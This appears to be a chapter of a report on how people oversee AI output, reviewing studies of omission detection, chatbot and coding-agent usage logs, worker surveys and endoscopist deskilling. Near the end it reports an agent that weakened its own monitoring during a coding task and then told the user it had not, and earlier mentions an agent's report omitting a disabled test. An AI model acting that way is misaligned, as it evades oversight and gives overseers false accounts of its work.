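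A model that grades the importance of clauses for its own summary may repeat the mistake it made in the summary. Using a different model to grade them does not fully solve this, because models disagree about importance. When two leading models graded the same medical details, their agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With written instructions on what counts as critical, the agreement between a pair of models was 0.66. A firm that regularly buys software could write similar instructions for its contracts, but someone would have to know enough about contracts to list termination as critical.

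In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead use past human decisions to judge what is important. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would have included in a summary. For each new summary, the system selects the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the top candidate omissions for 25 AI-written summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged importance.

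This result is encouraging, but such a detector depends on people who still decide for themselves what to include. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. If clinicians now mostly edit AI drafts, newer summaries will partly reflect what the AI models included. A detector trained on those summaries could fail to flag what the models left out.

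*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a fact that someone has already picked. The researchers change the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. This separated summaries with the fact from those without it fairly well, scoring between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 after the researchers adjusted for the effect of merely rewording the source, so even checking for a known fact is not always easy.

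### When there is no source to compare

A list made from a transcript contains only what someone said. If the doctor in the example never asked whether the patient smokes, that question will not be on the list, however good the model is. An overseer who sees only a coding agent's report on its own work has a similar problem. A second model given the agent's log could list every change and flag that the report doesn't mention the disabled test.

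Chen and colleagues argue that this limit applies to any reviewer, human or machine. Suppose a reviewer always judges correctly whether an item belongs on a list, but can judge only the items that come to mind. They can find every wrong item on the list and may notice some omissions, but there may be others they haven't thought of. To be sure the list is complete, they would need something else, such as knowing how many items there should be.

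Contracts often provide this, because their clauses are numbered. If the summary had a line for each clause, such as "31: not summarised", the manager could see the gap without first thinking of termination. These lines would work like the placeholders in *AbsenceBench*, but *AbsenceBench* tested models rather than people. A busy manager might skip a long list of clause numbers. Including the clause's heading, as in "31: Termination, not summarised", would be more likely to prompt a question. The supplier's possible bankruptcy has no clause number, so the manager would still have to think of that question without help.

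## Logs, surveys and reports from real use

People in an experiment usually know they will be tested, and they may check an AI's work more carefully than they would on a busy morning. Usage logs come from people doing their own work, and cover far more people than any experiment. But nobody randomly assigned those people to get more or less help, and a log records only what they typed or clicked. If the manager in the contract case thought of termination and looked it up in the agreement, the assistant's log would not show it.

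### Fewer questions about finished work

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured how often people question the output of its chatbot, Claude. It covered 9,830 conversations from one week in January, excluding greetings and other trivial chats. An AI model read each conversation and recorded which of 11 behaviours the user showed, such as stating a goal or checking a fact.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users behaved differently in these conversations:

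| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Built on earlier answers | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

People gave more instructions but were less likely to question the result, possibly because the work looked finished. If so, the effect could be stronger for unrequested work, because these users had at least thought about what they wanted before Claude made it, unlike the manager who found a contract summary in the inbox.

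Anthropic offers other explanations too. People may make artifacts mostly for tasks where looks or function matter more than facts, such as designing a web page. They may also check the results outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Checking outside the chat is a convincing explanation for bugs, since running a program is the quickest way to find out whether it works, but it is less convincing for omissions, because a program can run well without a safeguard that nobody thought to request.

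The instructions could also explain part of the largest drop. Someone who starts by giving Claude a goal, a format and examples has already supplied much of the context, so less is missing later. "Missing context" may cover both information Claude lacks about the user's situation and things it left out of its answer. The drop therefore doesn't directly measure how often people overlook omissions.

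Anthropic's figures imply that users built on earlier answers in about 94% of conversations with an artifact, such as a document, compared with about 85% of the rest. In the conversations with artifacts, users asked for changes but were less likely than in other conversations to ask about facts or reasoning.

Across the whole sample, users who built on earlier answers were 4 times as likely as other users to identify missing context and 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and ask follow-up questions, but notes that its results are only correlations. People have more chances to show every behaviour in a longer conversation. The categories also overlap, because a user who questions Claude's reasoning is usually building on an earlier answer.

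Users told Claude how to work with them in only 30% of conversations, for example by asking it to push back on their assumptions or say what it was unsure about. Such instructions let people ask for warnings about problems they haven't anticipated, although Claude still decides which problems to mention.

All of this comes from one week of conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone's questioning improved or worsened over time. Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones, and has already done so for users of its coding agent.

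### How people supervise an agent as they gain experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

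Taken alone, this could be a sign of automation complacency, but experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic thinks new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

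This account is plausible, but other things could raise the interruption rate. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some beginners also give up before reaching 750 sessions, and those who stay may have been more attentive, or more trusting, from the beginning.

Interruptions are also better evidence that people notice wrong actions than that they notice omissions. People most often interrupted to give Claude technical context or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). A user who sees Claude editing the wrong file can stop it, but nothing on the screen prompts the user to interrupt if Claude never checks whether a database has a backup.

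Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Such questions are useful when the agent is unsure what the user wants. But the most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, and a person choosing between those may not think to ask about others.

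Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this if people had sensibly reduced their supervision of a better agent. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so some of the successes could contain omissions that Claude missed.

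The figures are less reassuring for agents that businesses build on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Both percentages may be too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

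Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Software suits this approach because people can test it before release. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift away from step-by-step approval may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Contract review is closer to those fields than software is.

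### Whether people ask fewer questions overall

The many questions in chatbot logs suggest that AI assistance does not generally make people stop asking. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its consumer product, sorted messages by what the user wanted into "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something) and "expressing" (neither). The shares were 49%, 40% and 11%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. With 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, that is about 1.2 billion requests for information or advice every day.

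Search Engine Journal reports that information-seeking also grew, from 14% to 24% of use in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Total use grew too, so the number of information-seeking conversations rose even faster than their share.

But people had not necessarily become more curious. Chatterji and colleagues describe information-seeking on ChatGPT as a close substitute for web search, so many of these questions might otherwise have gone to Google. The category also includes requests for everyday facts, which have little to do with supervising an AI. Work is a better comparison for oversight, and the balance there was reversed. People asked ChatGPT to do something in 56% of work messages and asked for information or advice in 35%.

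The data also end before OpenAI launched Pulse in September 2025, so they could serve as a baseline for how much people asked when ChatGPT did little without being prompted. To find out whether Pulse or dots reduce asking, OpenAI could turn them on for a random group of users and compare how many questions that group and other users type, not counting suggestions they tap.

Google's AI Overviews come closer to anticipatory assistance, because a person who searches expecting a list of links may get a written summary above them without asking for one. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 searches from March 2025, using browsing data that 900 American adults agreed to share. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

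| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People who saw a summary were therefore less likely to open a page where they might have found something the summary left out. Summaries were typically 67 words long, so they must often have left out a great deal. Still, people who ended their session after reading one may have found what they wanted rather than given up on their question.

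Pages with and without an AI summary also came from different kinds of search. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why" and for 53% of those with ten or more words, but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may leave without clicking even if there is no AI summary, because the list of results shows the answer. Part of the gap in clicks would therefore probably exist without AI.

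Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to work out which ones had produced a summary. Some results will have changed by then, but random errors of this kind would make the gap look smaller. Google said the analysis had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them, according to *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). Google has an interest in making this claim, and the increase could include people rewording a search because the first summary didn't help. The claim is compatible with Pew's results, because people may ask Google more questions and still open fewer of the pages that its answers draw on.

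That combination would be bad for oversight, because someone who asks an AI five questions and never opens a source depends on the same system for all five answers. The manager could get accurate replies to several questions about price and data rules and still miss the termination clause, which ten minutes of reading the agreement would have revealed.

### What workers report about themselves

Logs don't record thoughts that people never type, so some researchers survey users. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least weekly. Participants described 936 examples of using AI at work, about three each, and reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took.

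Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. The inflated confidence that people showed after searching the web might therefore do less harm than it seems, although the workers' confidence may have come from real expertise.

Workers also said their effort had shifted toward checking the AI's information, fitting its answers into their work and looking after the task as a whole, so many of them had in effect become overseers. They reported thinking critically mainly to ensure the quality of their work, for example by comparing the AI's output with outside sources.

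Lee and colleagues warn of diminished skill and "long-term overreliance on the tool" (quoted in Campus Technology's *Study*, 2025). Their survey can't confirm either, because people answered it only once and were not tested. One harmless explanation for even the link between trust and less thinking is that people trust AI most on tasks it does well, where they have less reason to check it.

Self-reports are especially weak evidence about unasked questions, because people cannot report a question that never occurred to them. People can also misjudge how much they rely on a system, as Skitka's flight simulations suggested.

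Software engineers at Anthropic worry about losing skills for a reason closely related to oversight. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. According to a summary titled *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, staff estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive.

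Anthropic reports that some of them feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Supervising Claude requires the same skills that people may lose by relying on it. Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging gives this fear some support.

Claude also let the engineers take on unfamiliar work. One engineer could now work on user interfaces and databases that they "would've been scared to touch" before. This is a gain, and working in a new area can teach people what to ask about it, but it also means that they supervise AI where they know least about what could be missing.

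These are the impressions of a small group at a company that makes AI, and they don't show that anyone's skills have declined. In a survey of American health-care workers described in Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians had a similar worry, that relying too much on AI would make them lose their skills. For one medical skill, researchers have measured performance before and after AI arrived.

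### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can become cancerous, so doctors remove them. AI systems can analyse the video and mark suspected polyps on the screen without being asked, much like the aid that announced events in the flight simulations. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

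In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI during roughly the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once they had AI, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

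| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

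The last column makes this harder to interpret because, even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become worse at searching and the AI may have made up for only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

There is good reason to suspect that the mix of patients had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but a larger share were men, which would raise it. The researchers did not know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could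 not fully adjust for differences in risk.

The busier schedule may also have mattered, because doctors who rush may miss more polyps whether or not they have used AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The study had no comparable centres that had not introduced AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

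Doctors found about the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But advanced adenomas are rare, so a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

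| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss may disappear once people have worked without AI for a while. That would make it closer to a change in attention than to a lasting loss of ability.

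The Norwegian results have other explanations, though. The AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may have paid little attention to it and had no benefit to lose when it was removed. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations about two years after their first, on average, and would probably have improved anyway, which could hide a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

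The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The adjusted Norwegian results are still compatible with a true fall of about five percentage points in either group, close to the six-point fall in Poland.

Another study followed doctors at a single centre for three years after the centre introduced AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, reports that their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors with high initial detection rates improved, while those with low initial rates stayed about the same. The study team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues also object that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The editorial describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors after AI was withdrawn, but Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced doctors, who were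 still using it.

The Polish result is therefore a warning, but the later studies have not confirmed it. None of the three studies had a comparison group that never used AI, and having such a group is the main advantage of the controlled removal experiments. Endoscopists also face the same question in every examination, whether there is a polyp in view, so a decline in how well they search would not show that they had become worse at thinking of new questions.

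### When an agent gives a false answer

A good question also helps less if the AI answers it falsely. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had weakened its own monitoring during a routine coding task, then told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet.

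An overseer might have asked the right question, whether the monitoring was still in place, and been reassured by a false answer. To catch the error, they would have had to compare the program with its earlier version or consult a record that the agent could not change.
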